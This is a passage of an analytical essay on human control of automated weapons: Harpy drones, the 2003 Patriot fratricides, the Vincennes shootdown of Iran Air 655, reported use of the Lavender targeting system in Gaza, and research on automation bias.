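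Approval also requires a radio link, which an enemy with air defences to protect will try to jam. Scharre suggests that nearby crewed aircraft could keep control through short-range links that are harder to jam. Designers must still decide what a drone does when it loses contact. If it is allowed to attack only targets that a person has already approved, jamming makes it less useful but not more dangerous. If it is allowed to keep choosing new targets, jamming can raise the worst case to 400 again, and an army may discover this only when it most needs control.

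Limiting each drone to one missile needs no radio link, but it means the drones can destroy at most 50 real radars instead of 400. Each Harpy can already strike only once because it destroys itself when it attacks. According to Defense Update, a battery can launch up to 54 Harpies, so a fault shared by the whole battery could cause at most 54 wrong strikes before anyone reloaded.

The effect of a shorter flight depends on how often drones find targets. The table assumes that each drone finds one every half-hour, so it fires eight missiles in a four-hour flight and two in a one-hour flight. If drones find a target every minute, they use up their missiles in eight minutes, and the shorter flight doesn't reduce the number fired.

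How much this counts against the reply depends on whether the worst case matters more than the average. On average, the more reliable unsupervised drones (0.4) are slightly better than the less reliable drones with one missile each (0.5). But 400 wrong strikes in one afternoon could destroy an army's own air defences or bring another country into the war, while 400 spread over many years probably would not. Someone who accepts this has a reason to limit ammunition or require human approval even if the software is very good.

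It is also hard to know whether the chance of a shared fault is 0.1%. To be 95% confident that it is no higher, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Each trial would need different conditions typical of war, since testing 3,000 copies under the same conditions would not reveal a fault that only other conditions trigger. Expert judgement is not a dependable substitute. Scharre recalls the physicist Richard Feynman's finding, after the Challenger disaster, that estimates of the risk of losing a space shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. With this much uncertainty, nobody should have much confidence in a plan that is safe if the chance of a shared fault is 0.1% but unacceptable if it is 1%.

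Still, the example does not show that a person must approve every shot. Sending the drones out in small groups reduces the worst case by 90%, even if the drones in each group remain fully autonomous. Supporters of the reply can count this as restraint if they accept limits on how much a weapon can do before anyone checks it, as well as on how often it makes mistakes.

### Wood's reply: the fault lies in the use

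The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024) that reliability depends on the task, the setting and the user, so he would object to treating these drones as having a single, fixed reliability. A rifle that rarely jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert, and a trained marine who keeps the sand out will get better results than a novice. Wood adds that autonomous weapons also depend on the people who maintain them, load them and plan their missions.

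Wood also discusses anti-radiation missiles, which he says generally lock on to the strongest radio source within view and cannot tell civilian sources from military ones. If a crew fires one into an area that contains both, it may well hit a civilian radar. Wood calls this predictable misbehaviour. The missile did what its makers built it to do, and the fault lies with the people who negligently used it there.

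This is convincing for a weapon like HARM. The crew know how it works and which radar they want to hit, and they can find out what else nearby is transmitting. Manufacturers also give crews ways to use such weapons more carefully. For example, crews using AARGM can define zones where the missile may strike and zones it must avoid, according to the US Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR.

Harpy is a harder case for the argument. To foresee what a weapon will attack, an operator needs to know both the rule it follows and what is in the area. Harpy's operator may know the rule perfectly but have only a vague idea of what is in the area. Wood ties predictability to the particular user and setting, so by his own standard a weapon is not predictable for someone who does not know what it will find. He could consistently reply that launching it in ignorance is itself negligent, but that would rule out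 many of the uses that make a searching weapon attractive.

Harpy is more selective than the missile in Wood's example because it checks signals against a library, which helps with one kind of mistake but not another. Suppose first that a drone of this type destroys an airport radar because the radar's signal resembles a military radar's.

1. The recogniser failed, and so did the commander who sent the drone to an area with an airport.
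2. A person approving the attack would probably have refused if the drone had sent a picture of the runway. With only the signal to go on, they might have made the same mistake.
3. A better recogniser would have prevented the attack if the two signals differed enough for a machine to tell them apart.
4. One drone could destroy one radar, though others with the same library could make the same mistake.

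If the operator would have had a picture and engineers could have built a better recogniser, this case favours neither side. Suppose instead that the drone correctly identifies a military radar beside a block of flats. A drone with a more accurate recogniser would attack the same radar, but a person who saw the flats might refuse. This variant favours the critics, because the missing safeguard is a judgement about the site. Wood can still blame the commander who ordered the search, but a commander who had seen the site could have avoided both the harm and the blame.

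Wood's argument has two further limits. First, operators can be negligent only about dangers they know of or ought to know of. Wood's missile has a known limitation, whereas the F-22s had a fault that their pilots had no reason to expect. Competent users can work around a known limitation, but careful use is little protection against an unexpected fault unless it includes limits on how many weapons can fail at once. Second, Scharre warns that opponents may exploit a weapon's predictable responses to trick it into attacking the wrong thing. An enemy who knows that a drone attacks a certain type of signal could transmit that signal from a place where an attack would kill civilians.

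This does not require an operator to know the position of every target. Wood allows that a fully autonomous weapon might lawfully clear an enemy trench without supervision if it could operate only there and only for a short time. He compares this to shelling the trench, where the artillery crew makes no new judgement about each shell. Similarly, a commander using Harpy over a stretch of desert could know that there were no civilians or civilian transmitters there without knowing where the enemy radar was. For a search over a coastal city with an airport and a harbour, the commander would need to know what was near any radar that the drone might attack, and that knowledge would have to stay correct throughout the flight.

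## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, mistakenly destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Both times the software reported an enemy missile that was not there, and the soldiers in charge could have prevented the launch but did not. Official inquiries examined these shootdowns, so each error can be traced from the radar to the crew.

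### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where operators watch a screen. When the radar detects an object, the software uses its flight path and other features to classify it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The battery can also send the object a coded radio query, which equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically. This system is called identification friend or foe (IFF). After launch, the interceptor flies towards a calculated meeting point and then tracks the target with its own radar, as Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains.

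Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the attack, so a person is in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the attack, so the person is on the loop and Patriot counts as an autonomous weapon.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that a contractor's engineer told him the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where friendly aircraft fly. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the software was too "brittle" to use automatically against aircraft, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode.

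That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for people to manage each step of an interception. Hawley thinks the war left the Army overconfident. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the risks of automation in air defence, but the Army then reduced operator training and staffed its crews with less experienced people.

### The Tornado

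At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado with a crew of two was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), gives the following sequence.

1. The pilot began to descend, and the aircraft's flight path now met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile.
2. A symbol on the battery's screen showed such a missile coming directly towards the crew.
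3. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply.
4. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.
5. The interceptor hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed both men instantly.

The criteria were very broad because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world. The RAF's board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. Anyone who knew the criteria and the aircraft's route could have predicted the mistake.

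IFF should have identified the Tornado as friendly, but two IFF modes failed. The battery could send encrypted queries, but the Tornado could not answer them because its equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The aircraft might have answered an unencrypted query, but the battery did not have the codes for one.

The codes may have been missing because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board listed this "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working largely on its own, not that it fired by itself. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft.

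The board found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting might have prevented the shootdown. But the Army had trained crews to engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. US investigators found no negligence and nobody was disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

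Accounts differ on whether the battery was in automatic or semi-automatic mode. Scharre writes that it was in semi-automatic mode and that an operator approved the shot. Hawley implies it was in automatic mode. The British summary does not name the mode, but its statement that the crew "launched the missile" fits Scharre's account better.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone switched it to "ready".

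On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to their aircraft carrier. A Patriot battery reported an incoming ballistic missile to its headquarters, and a second battery closer to the front also detected one. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which describes the official findings, each report made the others involved more confident that the missile was real.

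*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a Texas television investigation that relied partly on unnamed Army sources, reports that the second battery's crew saw a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on their own position on their screen. With seconds left, an officer at headquarters ordered them to bring the launchers up, and two interceptors launched automatically. Pressing a key would have shown whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check. One of the F/A-18s went down, and its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

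Hawley says the officer only meant to prepare for an attack, and either did not know the battery was in automatic mode or forgot that in this mode a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. But the official findings, as The Washington Post describes them, were that headquarters ordered the launch. If Hawley is right, the second look failed because nobody could get a launcher ready without also letting it fire.

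It is also unclear what the radar had detected. The official investigators concluded that the operators had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley thinks that electromagnetic interference had created a false track where there was no object, and that the interceptor, launched at a missile that did not exist, homed in on the F/A-18 instead. Checking the target's speed would probably have exposed the error the investigators describe, but a false track might have had a missile's speed too. IFF could not have exposed a false track either, because there was no aircraft at that point to answer. Riggs reports that the battalion's data recorders were not working, so the question may be impossible to settle.

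The Army had some warning of false tracks. Before the invasion, Riggs's team watched soldiers in Kuwait prepare to respond to an apparent missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. An internal Army report that Riggs quotes describes similar problems at a battery in Jordan. Nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about those problems.

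Officers avoided the same mistake in two other cases. About 100 miles to the south, White's companion aircraft also appeared as a missile on another battery's screen. Riggs's sources say the officers there had an order to launch, but they were further from the front, took the time to examine the flight data, and held fire. The next day, the crew of the battery that had shot down White saw fifteen apparent missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire.

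### How often Patriot was wrong

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and judged eight successful and the ninth probably successful. Adding the two friendly aircraft makes 11 engagements, of which 18% were mistakes. Army investigators called that rate unacceptable, according to Scharre.

But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so Patriot crews shot down an aircraft on roughly one flight in 20,500. That is the average risk to a friendly aircraft per flight, whereas the earlier figure is the chance that a Patriot launch was a mistake. The two differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

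If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, and Patriot had engaged them all while crews still shot down two friendly aircraft, only 0.2% of engagements would have been mistakes, although the risk to each friendly flight would have been the same. In the actual war, a system that made a tenth as many mistakes per flight would have shot down 0.2 friendly aircraft on average, and about 2% of its engagements would have been mistakes. Wood's point that reliability depends on the setting applies here. The Defense Science Board similarly concluded that Patriot's "largely automatic" operation suited heavy missile attacks but not skies with many friendly aircraft.

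Two shootdowns are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If such errors occur independently, two in one campaign is compatible with a long-run average of about 0.2 to 7 per campaign. The errors may not have been independent, since batteries shared software and could pick up interference from each other.

The error rate of one in 20,500 is for the software and the crews together. Riggs writes that there were hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, and crews evidently did not fire at most of them. Without people to hold fire, the rate might have been much higher, so this figure cannot be used to estimate how safe Patriot would be without supervision.

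### Normal accidents and disciplined organisations

Scharre and Hawley both describe the shootdowns as "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have accidents, even if rarely. The parts of a complex system can affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before people can work out what is happening.

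The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. As Scharre retells it, moisture from a leaking seal shut down two water pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left their valve closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. Another valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one.

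The Tornado's loss looks similar. It involved broad criteria, a hidden power fault, missing codes, poor communications and a crew trained to trust the machine. Correcting almost any one of these might have saved the aircraft. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the new standby rule interacted with the automatic mode in a way the officer at headquarters seems not to have expected.

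People had foreseen many of the individual problems. IFF had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley nevertheless calls the shootdowns normal accidents, because specialists can predict what kinds of error people will make with automation but not when or how often. But an army that knows what kind of error to expect can at least prepare for it, so it is a poor excuse to call the shootdowns inevitable.

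Other researchers are more hopeful, pointing to organisations that run dangerous and complicated systems with few accidents, such as nuclear submarines, aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These "high-reliability organisations" defer to experienced operators, study their failures and stay suspicious when everything seems to be going well. Hawley says that Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. Training relied on rote drills, and soldiers moved on to other jobs before they became proficient.

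The Patriot case is usually contrasted with the US Navy's handling of Aegis, its air-defence system for warships. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the two and finds that organisations can use the same technology differently, depending on their doctrine, training and certification. It concludes that efforts to reduce automation bias can succeed, although accidents remain possible.

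The Navy's discipline in operating Aegis has not prevented every mistake. The USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, also an Aegis ship, shot down one American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Both aviators in the downed jet ejected safely. These cases do not show that Aegis is as dangerous as Patriot, because that comparison would require a count of engagements and friendly flights for both systems.

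The crews who held fire in April 2003 provide some evidence for each theory. The battery to the south had more time, which Perrow argues people need when something unexpected happens. The battery that had shot down White had learned from its mistake and behaved more like a high-reliability organisation the next day. Discipline alone seems unlikely to have been enough with an apparent missile seconds from impact.

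Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that both theories focus too much on what armed forces do with software after they receive it, whereas many accidents begin years earlier, when contractors design it with little input from the soldiers who will use it. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because its software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long.

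Hawley's account of Patriot supports Ding. Designers made automatic mode almost all or nothing, which gave operators few points at which to influence an attack. The Army also did most of its serious testing when the design was nearly complete and hard to change. Better drills could have taught the officer at headquarters what "ready" meant in automatic mode, but a designer could have removed the risk of misunderstanding it.

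### Bad classification or the automatic mode?

The four questions give different answers for the two aircraft.

| Question | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| What failed? | The missile criteria, IFF, communications and training | The radar track or its classification, and the order to make the launchers ready |
| Would a person approving each attack have prevented it? | Probably not: the crew could have held fire, but the symbol and the silent IFF both suggested a missile | Possibly, if approval had left time to check the track |
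| Would a better recogniser have prevented it? | Probably, with criteria that fitted Iraq's missiles | Yes, if the software misclassified the jet; if interference created the track, the radar also needed a way to reject it |
| How much harm could follow before anyone could intervene? | One aircraft per engagement, with other batteries at risk of the same error | One aircraft here, and possibly its companion |

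The British inquiry can be read as blaming classification and training. Tighter criteria or a working IFF would probably have saved the Tornado, and a more sceptical crew might have waited. The U.S. Army's remedies were largely of this kind. *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios for better communication and software that identifies objects more accurately. By the test set out earlier, the Tornado case supports the reply to the critics, because better recognition would probably have prevented the attack and the crew trusted the machine.

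Hawley puts more of the blame on the automatic mode and on the Army's willingness to rely on it. He argues that people are bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who has done little for hours must suddenly understand the situation and overrule a system that has far more data. Hawley thinks a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, and he is no longer sure what training would be adequate.

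This makes it hard to treat training as a separate cause. The Army taught crews to trust Patriot partly because ballistic missiles leave little time to question it, but that trust was dangerous when the apparent missile was an aircraft. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes the Army's admission in a briefing that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

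The F/A-18 shootdown is the better case for blaming the automatic mode, at least on Hawley's account, because in semi-automatic mode a ready launcher would have waited for an operator to authorise firing. But the Patriot crew believed a missile was about to hit them and might well have authorised it, so the case does not clearly favour either side.

Supervision did more to limit the damage than to prevent the first mistake. Scharre argues that people stopped these errors from turning into mass fratricide, and the fifteen false missiles on 3 April support this. An unsupervised battery with its launchers ready might have fired at all fifteen, which Riggs's sources believed were friendly aircraft. The episode illustrates damage potential, because each wrong engagement destroyed only one aircraft but the same fault kept producing new targets.

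After the second shootdown, the US Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence, and Patriot launched nothing more in that campaign. This was the safest way to prevent more friendly shootdowns, but it weakened the defence against missiles. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission to fire, and that it was lucky no more came. He accepts automatic fire against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm human operators. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training. Even separate controls for readying a launcher and letting it fire would have given commanders the second look they wanted, if the crew had enough time for it.

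## Iran Air Flight 655 and target lists in Gaza: errors with people approving the attack

In both cases a person approved the attack, so neither involved an autonomous weapon, but both are evidence on whether human approval is enough to prevent wrongful attacks. In 1988 the captain of an American warship fired at an airliner that his crew had mistaken for a fighter. In Gaza, according to Israeli intelligence officers, people often spent only seconds checking targets that software had suggested before approving air strikes on them.

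### The Vincennes and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis air-defence system recorded its radar data on magnetic tape, so investigators could compare what the sensors measured with what the crew said. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, and the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) contains his findings.

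American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. That morning Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter, and the ship later opened fire on the boats. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July holiday. Iran had also moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared.

Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas four minutes after the Vincennes started shooting. It was 27 minutes late, and its route to Dubai took it towards the ship. About three minutes into the flight, an operator reported that the aircraft had answered an identification query with a military code that Iranian F-14s used. One officer said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers acknowledged him. The label "F-14" stayed on the screen.

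Rogers had intended to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away. He waited because the ship had not detected the radar signals that an attacking fighter might be expected to send out. Then another operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending. Rogers fired two missiles at a range of about 10 nautical miles.

The tapes and the ship's own report from later that day describe very different aircraft.

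| | Recorded by Aegis at launch | Reported by the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification reply | A code in the mode that civilian aircraft use | A military code associated with F-14s |

The airliner had climbed steadily since take-off and never left its assigned air corridor. Its crew had not answered the ship's warnings, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the emergency frequency. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling.

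The Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the plane had been outside its normal corridor and diving at more than 500 miles an hour. It would have been hard to correct him without the tapes.

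### Why the crew saw an attacker

The false identification probably began with a console that was awkward to use. It sent queries to a set distance, which the operator had to change by hand as Flight 655 approached. He left it set to the airport's distance for about 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground may have answered instead. The main Aegis system never linked the military code to Flight 655.

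The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The operator who made most of them had a display that showed the altitude rising. Fogarty consulted a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. This operator was sure that an F-14 was attacking. He feared that the officers, absorbed by the gunboats, would forget the aircraft, so he reported its progress whenever there was a gap on the internal radio circuit. Witnesses said that by the end he was yelling.

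Stress probably made this worse. The Vincennes had not been in combat before. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other at the boats that books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation. The operator may have confused range with altitude on his display, or he may have read out only the range, which was falling, and listeners took it for altitude. At least three other people on watch said they had seen the aircraft descending or believed it was, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. One operator remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the altitude of the falling wreckage half a minute after the missile hit.

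Nobody corrected the error before it reached Captain Rogers. He relied on an experienced air-defence officer beside him, who passed on the reports without looking at his own display, which showed the correct altitude. The officer told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew and thought reliable. Rogers was watching large screens that could show an aircraft's position, course and speed but not its altitude.

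Time's *blaming men not machines* reported that the Navy had feared the disaster would discredit Aegis, but that the leaked findings blamed the operators. The Navy therefore had a reason to prefer this conclusion. But the finding that the radar data were right is well supported, because the tapes agreed with evidence from a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, and no later error by the crew could have changed them. Putting all the blame on the operators is less fair, since designers had left altitude off the large screens and made the identification console easy to misuse. Fogarty recommended changes to both.

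### Would the correct altitude have saved the flight?

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the last report of a rapid descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it probably made little difference, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship and Rogers had to treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile until someone proved otherwise.

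Crist's view seems more plausible. Rogers had already waited once because one sign of an attack was missing, and a steady climb would have given him another reason to wait. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile, and wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis system's data.

An Aegis ship on automatic might still have shot down the airliner. Crowe noted that the system was not designed to identify types of aircraft and left that to human judgement. A program that fired at any aircraft that approached the ship from Bandar Abbas and ignored warnings would have destroyed Flight 655 even with accurate radar data. A software warning that the aircraft was climbing might have helped the captain more than automating his decision.

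At least two crew members aboard the Sides recognised the aircraft as a civilian flight, and their captain judged that it was not a threat. His radar picture was similar to that of the Vincennes, but he was under less pressure because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gunfight. This is some evidence that human judgement can prevent a wrongful attack when people have the right information and are calm enough to use it. But nobody aboard the Sides stopped the Vincennes, and one of the officers did not recall hearing his own crew say that the aircraft was civilian.

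The Navy disciplined nobody. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Defense Secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. Both measures were meant to help people make the decision better, while leaving it to them.

### How Lavender reportedly chose people

In Gaza, the mistakes reportedly began with the software. *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister outlet Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They described a program called Lavender that looked for members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

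According to these sources, the process worked as follows.

1. The army gave Lavender data about people it already considered militants. The program learned which characteristics they had in common.
2. It compared these with surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
3. The army chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.
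4. An officer checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.
5. Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when the man was at home.
6. If the expected number of civilian deaths was within the permitted limit, the air force could bomb the house.

The magazine does not list the characteristics that Lavender used, but it quotes a book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, about how to build a similar system. His examples of characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Because these describe someone's associations and habits, they can easily fit a militant's relative or neighbour.

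The sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of them. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

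Checking that the target was a man could catch an error only when the target was a woman. B. said most of Lavender's errors arose because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. The check would miss these errors even if the officer performed it perfectly.

### What an error rate of 10% means here

Lavender reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. If 10% of those names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who were not militants. The army did not bomb everyone on the list, so this figure is not an estimate of how many people it killed by mistake.

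As with the Patriot shootdowns, the error rate is much lower when measured per person at risk. If 3,700 of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents were wrongly on the list, Lavender misclassified about one civilian in 600. The error rate of one in ten among people on the list matters more to an officer deciding whether to approve a strike, because the officer sees only people the program has already marked.

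The sample was probably large enough, since a result of 90% from 300 names would have a margin of error of about 3 or 4 percentage points. But there are other reasons to doubt that the figure applied to every list.

B. said that on days when the army ran short of targets, it attacked people with lower scores. Lowering the threshold adds people who look less like known militants, so the share of errors would normally rise. An error rate measured at one threshold is therefore a poor guide to the error rate at another.

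The definition of a militant was also loose. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the people who checked the sample used the same definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified militants. A mistake in the training data is a shared fault because it can put everyone with a similar pattern of calls on the list at once.

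The reported rule on civilian deaths caused harm that a better recogniser could not have prevented. Sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, although the number changed over time. Suppose the army bombs ten houses, killing a targeted man and five of his relatives in each, and one of the ten men was on the target list by mistake. A perfect recogniser would spare that man's household of six, but the other nine strikes would still kill 45 relatives.

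### The army's denial and later evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. The Washington Times (2024) quotes a statement in which the army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the IDF's description of Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom the army could attack. The IDF told the Guardian that it directs strikes only at military targets and follows the rule of proportionality. Its spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender a few days after the first reports, according to UPI (2024).

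Some of the disagreement may arise because the army's orders required an independent examination and officers under pressure to produce targets skipped it. But the sources also said that commanders had approved the shortcut, which contradicts the army's statement.

The claim that the army had no system for predicting who was a militant is hard to believe without qualification. In a 2023 lecture, a recording of which +972 Magazine obtained, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants, and said the army had used it in 2021. He also said people made the final decisions, as the army still maintains.

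The magazine's sources are anonymous and disagree on some points. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war, but others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into it. If both are right, the period in which officers barely checked the lists may have been short, or the lack of checking may have mainly affected later strikes on other targets. The army has not published the internal check that produced the 90% figure.

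RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence institute written about nine months into the war, concluded that the evidence pointed to speed rather than accuracy. It cautioned that outsiders could not fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems. No independent test of Lavender appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026.

The best-known later finding comes from an internal Israeli intelligence database, which indicated that 83% of the people killed in Gaza were civilians. +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, which looks back on two years of the magazine's reporting, mentions this finding. If the figure is right, the army's claims about proportionality are harder to accept. But it does not measure how often Lavender chose the wrong person. If every strike killed one correctly identified militant and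 five of his relatives, 83% of the dead would be civilians even though Lavender had made no mistakes. The database also covers people killed in attacks that did not involve Lavender.

### Automation bias in an experiment

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how people behave when a usually reliable machine gives them bad advice. Students did a simulated flying task in which they had to watch several gauges and respond when something went wrong. One group had only the gauges. Another also had a computer that announced problems and recommended what to do. The researchers told this group that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

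Sometimes the computer failed to announce a problem that the gauges showed. Students with the computer responded correctly to about 59% of these problems, compared with about 97% for students who had only the gauges. At other times the computer recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong. Students followed these recommendations about 65% of the time.

The experiment shows that people overlook what the machine does not report and follow its recommendations despite better evidence. Students in a simulator have less training and much less at stake than soldiers, so the percentages can't be applied directly to a war. But the students had the correct information in front of them and knew they could trust it. An officer who has not looked at the intelligence behind a name is in a worse position to notice a mistake.

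Automation bias explains only part of what the sources said about Gaza, because they described officers being told to accept Lavender's results as well as being tempted to. Training officers to be sceptical would not help much if their commanders told them not to check. Some sources also had reasons for trusting the machine. B. thought it was calmer than a soldier who had just lost a friend, which bears on whether software makes fewer errors than people.

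The Patriot crews in 2003 trusted a false symbol on a screen, whereas the crew of the Vincennes mostly trusted their equipment too little. The air-defence officer believed his colleagues over what his screen correctly showed. Operators also showed some automation bias when they accepted a stray military code on a console as coming from the airliner. A rule such as "trust the machine less" would have helped with the code but made the mistake about altitude worse.

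### Is human approval enough?

| Question | Flight 655 | Lavender, as its users described it |
|---|---|---|
| What failed? | The crew's reports of identity and altitude, and displays that made them hard to check | The classification of some people, and the check on their names |
| Would a person approving each attack have prevented it? | No, the captain approved it | Not in 20 seconds; a review of the evidence would probably have caught some errors |
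| Would a better recogniser have prevented it? | Possibly, if it had recognised the pattern of an airliner and the captain had believed it | It would have spared people marked by mistake, but not the families of real militants |
| How much harm could follow before anyone could intervene? | One airliner with 290 people on board | Many strikes over days or weeks, since the same errors could recur |

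Both cases count against the view that putting a person in the loop is enough. Rogers had the authority to refuse and more than three minutes' warning of a possible threat, but he still approved the attack. Officers reportedly approved strikes in Gaza all day with no real way to tell which names on the target lists were wrong.

These cases are also a problem for the reply to the critics, which recommends testing and restraint. According to the sources, the army tested Lavender, found that about one name in ten was wrong, and took this as a reason to check less. Testing protects civilians only if someone has decided in advance what result would be unacceptable and what to do if it occurs.

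Critics of autonomous weapons answer that neither case involved meaningful human control. By the ICRC's conditions for useful supervision, Rogers had the means to act, but he had false information and little time. The officers in Gaza could presumably have rejected a name, but they reportedly had 20 seconds and were not required to look at the evidence. The critics conclude that militaries should improve human control rather than remove it.

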